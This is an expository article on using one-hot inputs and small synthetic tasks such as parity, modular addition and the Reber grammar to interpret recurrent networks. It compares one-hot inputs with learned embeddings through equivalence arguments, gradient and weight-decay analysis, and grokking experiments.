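# One-hot inputs and small synthetic tasks as tools for interpreting recurrent neural networks

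## One-hot inputs, recurrent networks and synthetic tasks

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. The hidden state is all the network retains of the sequence so far. Engineers developed these networks for text, speech and other data in which order matters. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the targets, and nobody assigns a meaning to any entry of the hidden state.

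This makes a trained network hard to explain. Suppose the fourteenth number of the hidden state rises from 0.2 to 0.7 when the network reads the word "bank". The change might reflect a noun, a topic, a position in the sentence, or nothing that makes sense for that number alone. The input is no easier to interpret. In *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) trained a network with 1,000 hidden units on a vocabulary of 15,000 words, and each word reached those units as, in effect, a vector of 100 learned numbers. Explaining that network means accounting for one list of unlabelled numbers in terms of another. Since the late 1980s, some researchers have instead trained small networks on artificial tasks with a few symbols, often presenting each symbol in a code whose every entry has a known meaning.

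### Codes for symbols

A symbol is any item that the network receives as a unit, such as a letter, a word or a number, and the vocabulary is the set of all symbols that can occur. Take a vocabulary of three: a, b and c. A one-hot vector has one entry per symbol, with a 1 in the current symbol's place and 0 everywhere else:

$$a = (1,0,0), \quad b = (0,1,0), \quad c = (0,0,1)$$

Each entry in a one-hot vector stands for one symbol. For example, the second entry is 1 exactly when the symbol is b. The vectors for any two different symbols are √2 apart, so the encoding doesn't make a more similar to b than to c.

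A distributed code spreads each symbol over several entries and uses each entry for several symbols. Numbering the three symbols in binary gives a = (0,1), b = (1,0) and c = (1,1). This code is shorter than a one-hot code, but c shares one active entry with a and another with b, while a and b share none. Such overlaps can be useful for integers. *Let Me Grok for You* (2025) notes that one-hot codes contain no prior information about the data, whereas binary codes capture the order of the integers. For arbitrary symbols, the overlaps reflect only how the symbols were numbered, but a network may still exploit them.

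An embedding is a dense vector, usually learned, that replaces the one-hot vector as the network's input. Training might place a at (0.9, 0.1), b at (0.8, 0.2) and c at (−0.7, 0.6). The vectors for a and b are close together, perhaps because the two symbols occur in similar places, and neither coordinate corresponds to a particular symbol. A network with one-hot inputs still learns codes for its symbols, because its first weight matrix acts as an embedding, as *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) notes for feedforward networks.

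### Simple and gated recurrent networks

In the simple recurrent network, which Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, made widely known, the hidden units receive their own previous activations along with the new input:

$$h_t = f(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for the current symbol and $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state after the previous one. The input matrix $W_x$ holds the weights that carry the current input into the hidden units, $W_h$ holds the weights among the hidden units from one step to the next, and $b$ is a list of constants. The function $f$, often the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), squashes each entry into a fixed range. A second equation, the readout, turns the hidden state into an answer:

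$$y_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W_o h_t + b_o)$$

The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which yields one probability for each possible answer.

A hidden state can hold a lot of information, but keeping that information over many steps is hard. Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan (2015), in *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning*, point out that N units restricted to two values each could represent $2^N$ different states, and real units take many more than two values. But in a network with a single hidden unit and a recurrent weight of 0.5, an input's influence halves at every step (ignoring the squashing function), so about a millionth of it remains after twenty steps. The error signal that training sends back through the same connections fades in the same way. With a weight above 1, it can explode instead.

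The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, deals with fading by adding a second stored vector, the internal state $s_t$. Gates control what enters and leaves it. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies another number: at 0 it blocks the flow, at 1 it lets everything through. In the now standard version, with σ for the logistic function (which produces values between 0 and 1) and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the equations are:

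$$g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$
$$i_t = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)$$
$$f_t = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$
$$o_t = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)$$
$$s_t = i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot s_{t-1}$$
$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(s_t)$$

The vector $g_t$ is the candidate content. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it to store, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old internal state to keep, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the new internal state to expose to the rest of the network. Here $W_o$ and $b_o$ belong to the output gate, not to the readout. As long as the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, the internal state stays the same.

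Cho and colleagues proposed a lighter design with two gates and a single stored vector, now known as the gated recurrent unit or GRU:

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})$$
$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1})$$
$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U(r_t \odot h_{t-1}))$$
$$h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde h_t$$

The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the past goes into the new candidate $\tilde h_t$. The update gate $z_t$ mixes the old state with the candidate. In this version, a $z_t$ near 1 preserves the old state, but many later authors use the opposite convention. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) puts $(1 - z_t)$ in front of the old state, so a $z_t$ near 1 overwrites it. Readers need to know which convention a paper uses to interpret its plots of update-gate values.

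In a gated network, the current symbol can change both what the network stores and how it treats what it has already stored, because the symbol enters an LSTM through four input matrices and a GRU through three. An LSTM carries two vectors to the next step and a GRU carries one, so Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs for experiments that alter the stored state.

### Parity, modular addition and grokking

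A synthetic task uses data generated by a known rule, so the correct computation is known in advance. Running parity is about the smallest example. The network reads a string of 0s and 1s and, after each symbol, outputs 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For the string 110100, the correct outputs are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained GRUs with six hidden units on strings of six symbols.

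Two states are enough to solve parity, "even" and "odd": a 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing. A machine of this kind is a finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, a starting state and a transition function δ that fixes the next state from the current state and the incoming symbol:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, x_t)$$

The recurrent update has the same form, since $h_t$ also depends only on $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$. This similarity is a reason to look for an automaton inside a trained network. However, the hidden state is a point in a continuous space rather than one of a few discrete states, so two strings that lead the automaton to the same state may leave the network at different points.

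Modular addition means adding integers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. With p = 113, the input "100, 50" has the answer 37, because 150 − 113 = 37. Some versions use longer sequences. In *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025), the network reads a varying number of integers and must then output their sum modulo m. An automaton with m states, one for each possible running total modulo m, can compute this sum, and parity is the case m = 2. The two-number version is useful because its possible inputs are few enough to list in full. For p = 113 there are 12,769 pairs, so a researcher can train on some and test on all the rest.

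Tests of that kind revealed grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer, which has no recurrent hidden state, on half of all the equations for division modulo 97. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on those equations within 1,000 optimisation steps, but showed hardly any sign of generalising to the other half before step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to reach similar accuracy there. Yurshevich and Khomich, in *Grokking revisited*, also observed grokking in a recurrent network, a modified LSTM trained on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 113.

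A network may acquire the method before the late jump in accuracy. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes feedforward networks trained on modular addition with so many wrong labels that they never generalised and answered only 0.40% of cases correctly. Their input weights still followed the right kind of periodic patterns, and idealised networks built from those patterns reached 95.8% accuracy. Because the networks were feedforward, this result is only a reason for caution about recurrent ones.

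### The Reber grammar

In 1967, the psychologist Arthur Reber published a small artificial grammar for experiments on how people learn rules without noticing. It generates strings by a random walk between states, adding a letter at each move. Every string starts with B and ends with E.

| Current state | Possible letters and the states they lead to |
|---|---|
| 1 (after B) | T → 2, P → 3 |
| 2 | S → 2, X → 4 |
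| 3 | T → 3, V → 5 |
| 4 | X → 3, S → 6 |
| 5 | P → 4, V → 6 |
| 6 | E, end of string |

The table is a finite automaton. BTSSXXTVVE, one of the legal strings on the teaching page *Reber Grammar*, takes it through states 1, 2, 2, 2, 4, 3, 3, 5 and 6. BPTVVB is illegal because its final B occurs in state 6, where only E is allowed.

In next-symbol prediction, the network reads such a string one letter at a time and predicts the next letter. Most states offer a random choice between two letters, so the network can at best identify the legal continuations. To do that, it has to retain some information about earlier letters, because the current letter alone does not determine what can follow. After a V, for example, the string may be in state 5, where P or V follows, or in state 6, where only E follows. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent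 Networks*, gave this task to a simple recurrent network with six input units, one per symbol, and only three hidden units.

Their symbols also formed a controlled vocabulary, a small set whose frequencies and permitted orders the researcher fixes. Frequencies can matter as much as order. Cleeremans and colleagues built a second grammar in which the last letter depends on the first, with the same stretch of grammar in between. When every branch of that stretch was equally likely, a network with 15 hidden units still predicted neither ending more strongly than the other after 2.4 million letters. The researchers then made the branch probabilities depend on the first letter, without changing which strings were legal. A network trained on these strings predicted the ending correctly in 66.9% of trials when tested on strings from the original grammar.

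### Repeating a sequence and finding the second-largest number

In the repeat task of Csordás and colleagues, the network reads up to nine symbols drawn at random from a set of 30, then a marker S, and must reproduce the sequence. After "b d a c S" the correct output is "b d a c". The hidden state must hold the whole sequence by the time the marker arrives, so the task directly tests how that state stores several items and their order.

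*AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, includes a task that uses real numbers instead of symbols. The network reads a sequence of numbers and must output the position of the second-largest. For 0.3, −1.2, 2.0, 0.9, the answer is the fourth position. Each number enters directly through a single input unit, so no one-hot encoding is needed. These networks have no constants $b$. With $d$ hidden units and $n$ numbers to read, they have $d + d^2 + nd$ weights, which is ten for $d = 2$ and $n = 2$.

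### Three separate choices

Researchers use one-hot inputs partly because they build in no similarity between symbols. If a trained network treats a and b as similar, that similarity came from the training data or the training process, not from the input encoding. Elman used one-hot vectors for words for this reason.

The synthetic task also provides a standard to compare the network with. Elman also used a stream of bits in which every third bit is 1 exactly when the two random bits before it differ. A perfect predictor has to guess two bits out of three and can be sure of the third, so its average accuracy is 66.7%. Lipton and colleagues report that Elman's network came close to this. But knowing the rule is not enough to tell which method a network uses to follow it. A network could get parity right on six-bit strings by switching between two states, by counting the 1s, or by memorising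 all 64 strings.

Finally, small networks allow exhaustive tests that would require sampling in a large network. He and colleagues tested every possible set of hidden units in their six-unit GRUs by replacing the set's activations with those from another string. They computed how often the output changed as expected over all 512 input combinations in their design, so the success rates are exact.

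Researchers make these choices independently of one another. Csordás and colleagues used a synthetic task with 30 symbols but gave their networks learned embeddings. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) covers the same problem as Yurshevich and Khomich, addition modulo 113 with 30% of the pairs for training, but uses a trainable embedding layer, whereas Yurshevich and Khomich used one-hot vectors. The two networks also have different architectures, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the input encoding. Work on feedforward networks also varies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses one-hot inputs, while *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses learned embeddings for addition modulo 97. Even with a small vocabulary, there can be too many inputs to check them all. Thirty symbols in nine positions make almost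 20 trillion sequences, and Csordás and colleagues trained on one million.

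## What the mathematics says about removing the embedding layer

The hidden units of a recurrent network receive the input vector only after the input matrix has multiplied it. For a one-hot vector, this product is very simple. Take two hidden units and the three symbols a, b and c, and call the input matrix of this one-hot network M:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.9 & 1.8 & -0.8 \\ -0.6 & -0.2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

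When the network reads b, the input is (0, 1, 0). The zeros remove the first and third columns of the input matrix M and the 1 keeps the second, so the hidden units receive (1.8, −0.2). In general, if the current symbol is the kth in the vocabulary, the product $M x_t$ is column k of M. The matrix is therefore a lookup table with one column per symbol and one row per hidden unit.

An embedding layer is also a lookup table. Let E be the embedding matrix, with one column per symbol. *Efficient Character-level Document Classification by Combining Convolution and Recurrent Layers* (2016) uses this layout, while *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) stores the symbols as rows and multiplies from the other side. Let the columns of E be the embeddings of a, b and c from the earlier example, and let an input matrix $W_x$ carry them to the two hidden units:

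$$W_x E = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.8 & -0.7 \\ 0.1 & 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.9 & 1.8 & -0.8 \\ -0.6 & -0.2 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The product is M, so for each symbol the hidden units receive the same two numbers in both designs. If the two networks also share their recurrent weights, constants and starting state, they go through the same hidden states on every string. Removing the embedding layer therefore moves the lookup table into the first weights.

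The same holds for gated networks. All four input matrices of an LSTM, or all three of a GRU, receive the same embedding, so a researcher can stack them vertically and multiply the result by the embedding matrix E.

The two matrices merge only if there is no non-linear operation between them and the network doesn't use E elsewhere, for instance in the readout. The identity doesn't apply to a network that receives integers as plain numbers, like the "no embedding" networks in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*. A paper that mentions one-hot inputs may still use an embedding layer. For example, *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026) defines a feedforward network that passes one-hot vectors through an embedding matrix and then another weight matrix.

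### How wide the embedding must be

Any network with an embedding can be converted into an exactly equivalent one-hot network by replacing its input weights $W_x$ with the product $W_x E$, where $E$ is the embedding matrix. Whether the reverse is possible depends on the embedding width m, the number of coordinates per symbol. Each column of $W_x E$ is a linear combination of the m columns of $W_x$, so the product's rank (its number of linearly independent columns) is at most m. A one-hot input matrix with R rows and V columns can have any rank up to the smaller of R and V, so an embedding cannot reproduce all such matrices if m is smaller than both R and V.

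A wider one can. With m = V, let E be the identity matrix, so that each symbol's embedding is its own one-hot vector, and set $W_x = M$. With m = R, store the columns of M in E and let $W_x$ be the identity. Any extra width can be filled with zeros. With the constants held fixed, the two designs can therefore express the same functions when

$$m \ge \min(V, R)$$

In the example, the smaller number is 2. With an embedding of width 1, all three columns of M would have to be multiples of a single vector, but (1.9, −0.6) and (−0.8, 2.5) are not multiples of each other.

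Small tasks often satisfy the condition. *Subregular Complexity and Deep Learning* (2017) trained simple recurrent networks and LSTMs to decide whether strings belong to small formal languages, with the embedding as wide as the hidden layer (10, 30 or 100 units). In a simple recurrent network, R is the number of hidden units, so this width is enough for any vocabulary. In an LSTM, R is four times that number, so a 10-wide embedding can match every one-hot matrix only if the vocabulary has at most 10 symbols.

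In networks for real language, the embedding layer usually keeps the rank of the combined matrix far below what one-hot inputs would allow. The translation network of Cho and colleagues represented each word with 100 numbers, which limited the rank to 100. With one-hot inputs, the rank could have reached 3,000, three times the number of gated hidden units.

### Which numbers have a fixed meaning

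Suppose a researcher multiplies every embedding by an invertible matrix A and changes $W_x$ to compensate:

$$(W_x A^{-1})(A E) = W_x E$$

The outputs stay the same, but the embeddings change. If A multiplies the second coordinate by 10, b moves from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.8, 2) and c from (−0.7, 0.6) to (−0.7, 6). Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is a common measure of how alike two embeddings are. For b and c, it rises from −0.58 to 0.88, so the two symbols look dissimilar in the original coordinates and alike in the new ones.

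*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists this freedom for any two weight matrices with nothing between them. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured its effect in trained feedforward networks by transforming the hidden vectors just before the final linear layer. In a handwritten-digit classifier, all predictions stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two hidden vectors changed by 0.13 on average. The average overlap between the sets of ten nearest neighbours before and after the transformation was 0.72, where 1 means identical sets.

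How a network was trained can narrow this freedom. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied linear recommender models, which also multiply two learned matrices. If training penalises only the product, each coordinate can be rescaled freely, and one choice of scales makes the similarity between any two different items zero. If training penalises each matrix separately, only rotations and reflections remain, and these preserve angles. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem disappears when a model constrains its embeddings to unit length. That is a fair point about cosines, but a rotation can still mix the coordinates, so no single coordinate of an embedding has a meaning of its own.

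A network with one-hot inputs has no such coordinates to interpret. The entry 1.8 in M is the amount b adds to the first hidden unit's total before the squashing function. A researcher who has trained a network with an embedding can get the same table by computing $W_x E$, which is the same for every choice of A. Steck and colleagues similarly suggest comparing items in recommender models after multiplying the matrices back together. One-hot inputs make this multiplication unnecessary, but they provide no information about a finished network that the product doesn't.

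Some ambiguities remain in the one-hot design. The first concerns the constants b. The network adds exactly one column of M at each step, so a researcher can add a vector c to all the columns and subtract it from the constants without changing anything:

$$M' = M + c\,\mathbf{1}^\top, \qquad b' = b - c$$

Here $\mathbf{1}^\top$ is a row of V ones. The −0.8 in the top row does not show on its own that the symbol c inhibits the first unit, because adding 1 to the whole row and subtracting 1 from the unit's constant makes the entry positive without changing what the network computes. The difference between two symbols does have a fixed meaning, since adding the same number to every entry leaves it unchanged. In the top row, the entry for b always exceeds the entry for c by 2.6. To compare networks, a researcher can subtract each row's mean from its entries and add that mean to the unit's constant.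 The GRU equations of Cho and colleagues have no constants, so the ambiguity doesn't arise there.

The constants also relax the width condition slightly. They can absorb one symbol's column, which leaves V − 1 columns for the embedding to reproduce. If training can adjust the constants freely, a width of min(V − 1, R) is enough. Parity has two symbols, so it needs only one coordinate.

Hidden units have no natural order either. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged, so a network with six hidden units has 720 equivalent orderings. Their scale may be arbitrary too. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise, so doubling the input doubles the output. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the resulting rule for feedforward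 layers, which is that the function stays the same if a unit's incoming weights and constant are multiplied by any positive α and its outgoing weights are divided by α. The same rule covers the connections between hidden units in a recurrent network, provided the unit's starting state is also multiplied by α. A unit's weight onto itself is both incoming and outgoing, so the two changes cancel and it stays the same.

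Tanh doesn't allow this rescaling, but it allows a change of sign, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). So two networks may have learned the same solution even if a symbol has a large positive weight in one and a large negative weight in the other.

These freedoms are much smaller than the freedom in the embedding coordinates. The squashing function acts on each hidden unit separately, so mixing two units before applying it generally gives a different result from mixing them afterwards. The embedding coordinates have no such constraint. Within a single row of M, the ratio between two differences stays the same under every change described above. In the top row, for example, a exceeds c by 2.7 and b exceeds c by 2.6, so the ratio is 2.7/2.6 in every equivalent version.

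### How the gradients differ

Two designs that can express the same functions may still learn different ones. Let $\delta_t$ be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the total input of the hidden units at step t, before squashing. Define

$$G = \sum_t \delta_t x_t^\top$$

Since $x_t$ is one-hot, column k of G is the sum of $\delta_t$ over the steps at which symbol k occurs. The gradients for the one-hot design and the embedding design are:

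$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial M} = G, \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_x} = G E^\top, \quad \frac{\partial L}{\partial E} = W_x^\top G$$

After one step of plain gradient descent with a small learning rate η, the table that the hidden units see changes by

$$\Delta M = -\eta\, G$$

in the one-hot design and, leaving out a term in η², by

$$\Delta (W_x E) = -\eta\,(W_x W_x^\top G + G E^\top E)$$

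in the embedding design. The term $W_x W_x^\top G$ changes only the columns of symbols that occurred. The term $G E^\top E$ also changes the others, in proportion to the dot products between embeddings. Suppose a batch contains only the symbol a. In the one-hot design, only the column for a moves. In the embedding design, the dot product of a and b is 0.74 and that of a and c is −0.57, so the column for b moves in the direction of a's error signal and the column for c moves against it.

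This sharing between symbols is the usual argument for embeddings. As *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* explains, a model trained on many examples of "dog" but few of "cat" can apply what it has learned about "dog" to "cat" if the two words have similar vectors. This benefit depends on related symbols already having similar vectors. With randomly initialised embeddings, the dot products are random at first, and in a task with arbitrary symbols there may be no useful similarity to learn.

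*Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* points out that the embedding of a rare symbol receives few gradient updates, while weight decay shrinks it at every step. The same is true of a rare symbol's column in the one-hot matrix M. The embedding design differs in that each matrix's gradient contains the other matrix. If $W_x$ and E are both zero, both gradients vanish and neither matrix can start to learn, whereas M still receives the full gradient G when it is zero. The paper connects this coupling with delayed generalisation in feedforward networks.

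### How weight penalties differ

Researchers often add an L2 penalty to the training loss, which is a constant times the sum of the squared weights. It has a different effect on two matrices than on their product. To see why, write M in terms of its singular values, the factors $s_1, s_2, \dots$ by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions:

$$M = P S Q^\top$$

Here S is diagonal and holds the singular values $s_i$, and the columns of P and of Q are perpendicular unit vectors. The rank of M is the number of nonzero singular values. The squared Frobenius norm $\|M\|^2$, the sum of all squared entries, equals the sum of the $s_i^2$. The nuclear norm $\|M\|_*$ is the sum of the $s_i$.

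In the one-hot design the penalty is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\|M\|^2 = \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i^2$$

In the embedding design it is $\frac{\lambda}{2}(\|W_x\|^2 + \|E\|^2)$, which depends on how the product is split into two matrices. No split can cost less than the nuclear norm of the product:

$$\|W_x E\|_* \le \|W_x\|\,\|E\| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|W_x\|^2 + \|E\|^2\right)$$

*Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) shows that splitting each singular value evenly between the two matrices reaches this bound, with $W_x = P S^{1/2}$ and $E = S^{1/2} Q^\top$. Each matrix then has squared norm $\sum_i s_i$, so the penalty is $\lambda \|M\|_*$. This split requires an embedding at least as wide as the rank of $M$. In the worked example, half the sum of squares is 8.7 for the original matrices, 24.0 after the second coordinate is multiplied by 10, and 5.1 for the best split of the same product.

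*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proves that training ends at such splits. Every local minimum of the loss with penalties on both factors is also a local minimum of the loss with a nuclear-norm penalty on the product, within the rank that the factors allow. At each of these minima, $W_x^\top W_x = E E^\top$. If the embedding uses its full width, the only remaining freedom is to rotate or reflect the embedding coordinates, which agrees with what Steck and colleagues found for recommender models.

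The nuclear norm favours low rank because its pressure on a singular value doesn't weaken as the value shrinks. Reducing a singular value from 0.1 to 0 saves 0.1λ under the nuclear norm but only 0.005λ under the Frobenius penalty. Kobayashi and colleagues worked out the consequence for a linear network that learns a target matrix. With penalties on two factors, a target singular value s becomes s − λ, or 0 if s is smaller than λ. With a penalty on a single matrix it becomes s/(1 + λ), which is never 0. For λ = 0.4:

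| Singular value of the target | Learned with two penalised factors | Learned with one penalised matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.14 |

The two factors end up with rank 3, while the single matrix keeps rank 5. These formulas assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally strong. One-hot vectors for equally frequent symbols satisfy this up to a constant. The formulas don't cover a recurrent network with a squashing function, although the theorem about local minima holds for any differentiable loss.

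If the combined input matrix of a network with an embedding has only a few directions, the task may need only those few, or the penalty may have removed the rest. Two existing methods could help distinguish these explanations. *Exploring Low Rank Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) discusses "Frobenius decay", which penalises the product of two factors as if it were one matrix. This would give the embedding design the one-hot design's penalty. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) applies a nuclear-norm penalty directly to single weight matrices, in transformers with up to 500 million parameters. This would give the one-hot design the embedding design's penalty.

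The nuclear-norm result also requires a penalty on both factors. If only $W_x$ is penalised, training can shrink $W_x$ and enlarge E by the same factor, making the penalty arbitrarily small without changing the product. According to *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), researchers often leave the embedding unregularised, even though it is the largest layer in most language applications.

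### Weight decay in AdamW

Many current experiments use the optimiser AdamW, whose weight decay is not exactly an L2 penalty. Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each step. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) shows that this is equivalent to an L2 penalty in plain gradient descent, but not in the optimiser Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. If the loss includes an L2 penalty, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so weights with large gradients shrink relatively little. The paper introduces AdamW, which applies the decay separately, at the same rate for all weights.

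It is less clear what AdamW minimises instead. Xie and Li (2024) proved in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if AdamW converges when every step uses all the training data, it reaches a point that satisfies the standard optimality conditions for the original loss with no weight allowed to exceed 1/λ in size, where λ is the decay factor. This constrains individual weights, not singular values. Kobayashi and colleagues found that when the weights stay far below this limit, the endpoint matches that of training with an L2 penalty whose strength is proportional to ε, a small constant that keeps Adam from dividing by zero.

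The language-model experiments used an ε of $10^{-8}$, which would make the equivalent penalty tiny. Stronger weight decay still clearly lowered the rank of matrix products in the attention layers of a transformer with 125 million parameters, so the effect probably arises during training rather than from the point where training would eventually converge. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* also reports falling rank for the product of the embedding and the first weights in feedforward networks trained with Adam and weight decay. For a recurrent network trained with AdamW, the nuclear norm is a reasonable but not certain guide to the effect of an embedding.

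### The number of weights

For large vocabularies, the strongest practical argument for an embedding is its size. Consider an LSTM with 650 hidden units and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Its four input matrices have 4 × 650 = 2,600 rows in total. With one-hot inputs they need

$$2{,}600 \times 50{,}000 = 130 \text{ million weights}$$

With an embedding of width 650, the embedding matrix has 650 × 50,000 = 32.5 million weights and the input matrices have 2,600 × 650 = 1.69 million. The total is 34.19 million, about a quarter of the 2,600 × 50,000 = 130 million weights the input matrices would need without an embedding.

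The embedding saves weights only by limiting the rank, here to 650 instead of 2,600. An embedding of width m needs m(V + R) weights, compared with VR for the one-hot design. To represent every matrix the one-hot design can, the embedding needs width m = min(V, R). At that width it uses VR + m² weights, which is more than the one-hot design uses. In the LSTM, the embedding saves weights as long as its width is below about 2,470.

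In small networks, an embedding layer doesn't reduce the number of weights. The Reber-grammar network of Cleeremans and colleagues had 6 × 3 = 18 input weights, and an embedding of width 3 would have raised the total to 6 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 27.

One-hot inputs can be fast even with a large vocabulary, because a program can fetch the word's column of the weight matrix directly instead of multiplying by thousands of zeros. For each word, the one-hot LSTM reads 2,600 stored numbers. The version with an embedding reads 650, then performs 1.69 million multiplications to turn them into the same 2,600 inputs.

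## Experiments that change only the input layer

A network with one-hot inputs and one with a wide enough learned embedding can express the same functions, but gradient descent trains them differently, and we need experiments to measure how much this matters. Nearly all the relevant experiments use feedforward networks or transformers. No published study seems to compare one-hot inputs with a learned embedding in the same recurrent network on the same task, so the evidence about recurrent networks is indirect. Most of the experiments measure grokking, in which a network generalises long after it fits the training data, because the length of the delay is easy to compare across designs.

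### Four codes for the same numbers

*Let Me Grok for You* tests the input code most directly. It trains a three-layer feedforward network on 25% of the pairs in addition modulo 113, with each number in one of four fixed codes: one-hot, binary, vectors from an OpenAI text-embedding model, or a Fourier code. The Fourier code represents the number *a* by the cosine and sine of 2π*ka*/113 for seven values of *k*. Each cosine-sine pair places *a* on a circle, where adding two numbers means adding their angles, so this code already contains much of the solution.

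The network grokked with one-hot vectors and with the text model's vectors. With the binary code, test accuracy rose steadily during training, and with the Fourier code the network generalised perfectly as soon as it had memorised the training pairs. The researchers tuned the learning rate, weight decay and initial weight size separately for each code, so poor settings are an unlikely explanation for the difference. Length is a more serious confound, because the two codes that led to grokking have 113 and 128 entries, while the other two have 7 and 14. But the binary code did not remove the sharp transition for modular multiplication, so a short code is not enough by itself, and the information it gives about the task also matters.

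A network with one-hot inputs has to build a useful representation of them in its first weight matrix. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) showed how such a representation produces generalisation. Their toy network adds the learned vectors of two numbers and passes the sum to a decoder. If the vectors for 5 and 9 have the same sum as those for 6 and 8, a decoder that has learned 6 + 8 = 14 also gets 5 + 9 right, even if that pair never occurred in training. When the vectors are evenly spaced along a line, all pairs of numbers with the same total have the same vector sum, which almost never happens with random vectors. Liu and colleagues predicted each network's accuracy from its learned vectors alone, and the predictions agreed well with the measured accuracy.

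### With and without an embedding layer

*Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* attributes much of the delay between fitting the training data and generalising to the embedding layer. It compares two versions of feedforward networks that read two numbers and codes for the operation and the equals sign. One version received each item as a plain integer, the other as a learned vector of 128 entries. On addition, the version without embeddings generalised while it was still fitting the training data, but the version with embeddings generalised only after a delay. On multiplication, the version without embeddings never generalised, and the version with embeddings generalised late.

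The plain integers in this experiment carry size and order, so it does not compare one-hot inputs with embeddings alone. The order helps with modular addition but not with modular multiplication, although the two tasks are closely related. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 from exponent 0 to 5 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying the numbers 1 to 6 modulo 7 is therefore the same task as addition modulo 6 with the symbols renamed. Renaming makes a large difference to a network that receives plain integers, but none to one that receives symbols without an order, whether as one-hot vectors or through a randomly initialised embedding. This probably explains most of the result.

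A control experiment by Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, comes closer to the right comparison. Their feedforward network received two one-hot vectors side by side and learned addition modulo 97, reaching 95% test accuracy at about step 12,600. They then replaced its first weight matrix with a product of two trainable matrices without limiting the rank, which amounts to adding a linear embedding layer and leaves the set of possible functions unchanged. This split alone changed when grokking began. They note that without this control, low rank would have wrongly seemed to speed up grokking. This implies that the split itself made grokking start earlier, so an embedding layer doesn't always delay generalisation.

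When Mehendale and Chopra capped the rank of a transformer's embedding matrix, 15 of 20 runs failed to grok. An embedding whose rank is too low can therefore prevent a network from finding a solution that a higher-rank one would allow.

*Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* also proposes two mechanisms for the delay. One is that rare symbols get too few gradient updates. To test this, the researchers varied how evenly the training set covered the symbols. With small batches, the networks generalised faster with even coverage than with random coverage, but this advantage faded above batch sizes of about 512. With skewed coverage, the networks fitted the training data but failed to generalise. However, a skewed training set also contains less information about some symbols, which could cause the same failure.

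Rare updates cannot explain every case of grokking. Jeong and colleagues used all the training data at every step, so every symbol received a gradient each time, yet their networks still took tens of thousands of steps to generalise. When they switched to small batches, memorisation and generalisation happened at almost the same time.

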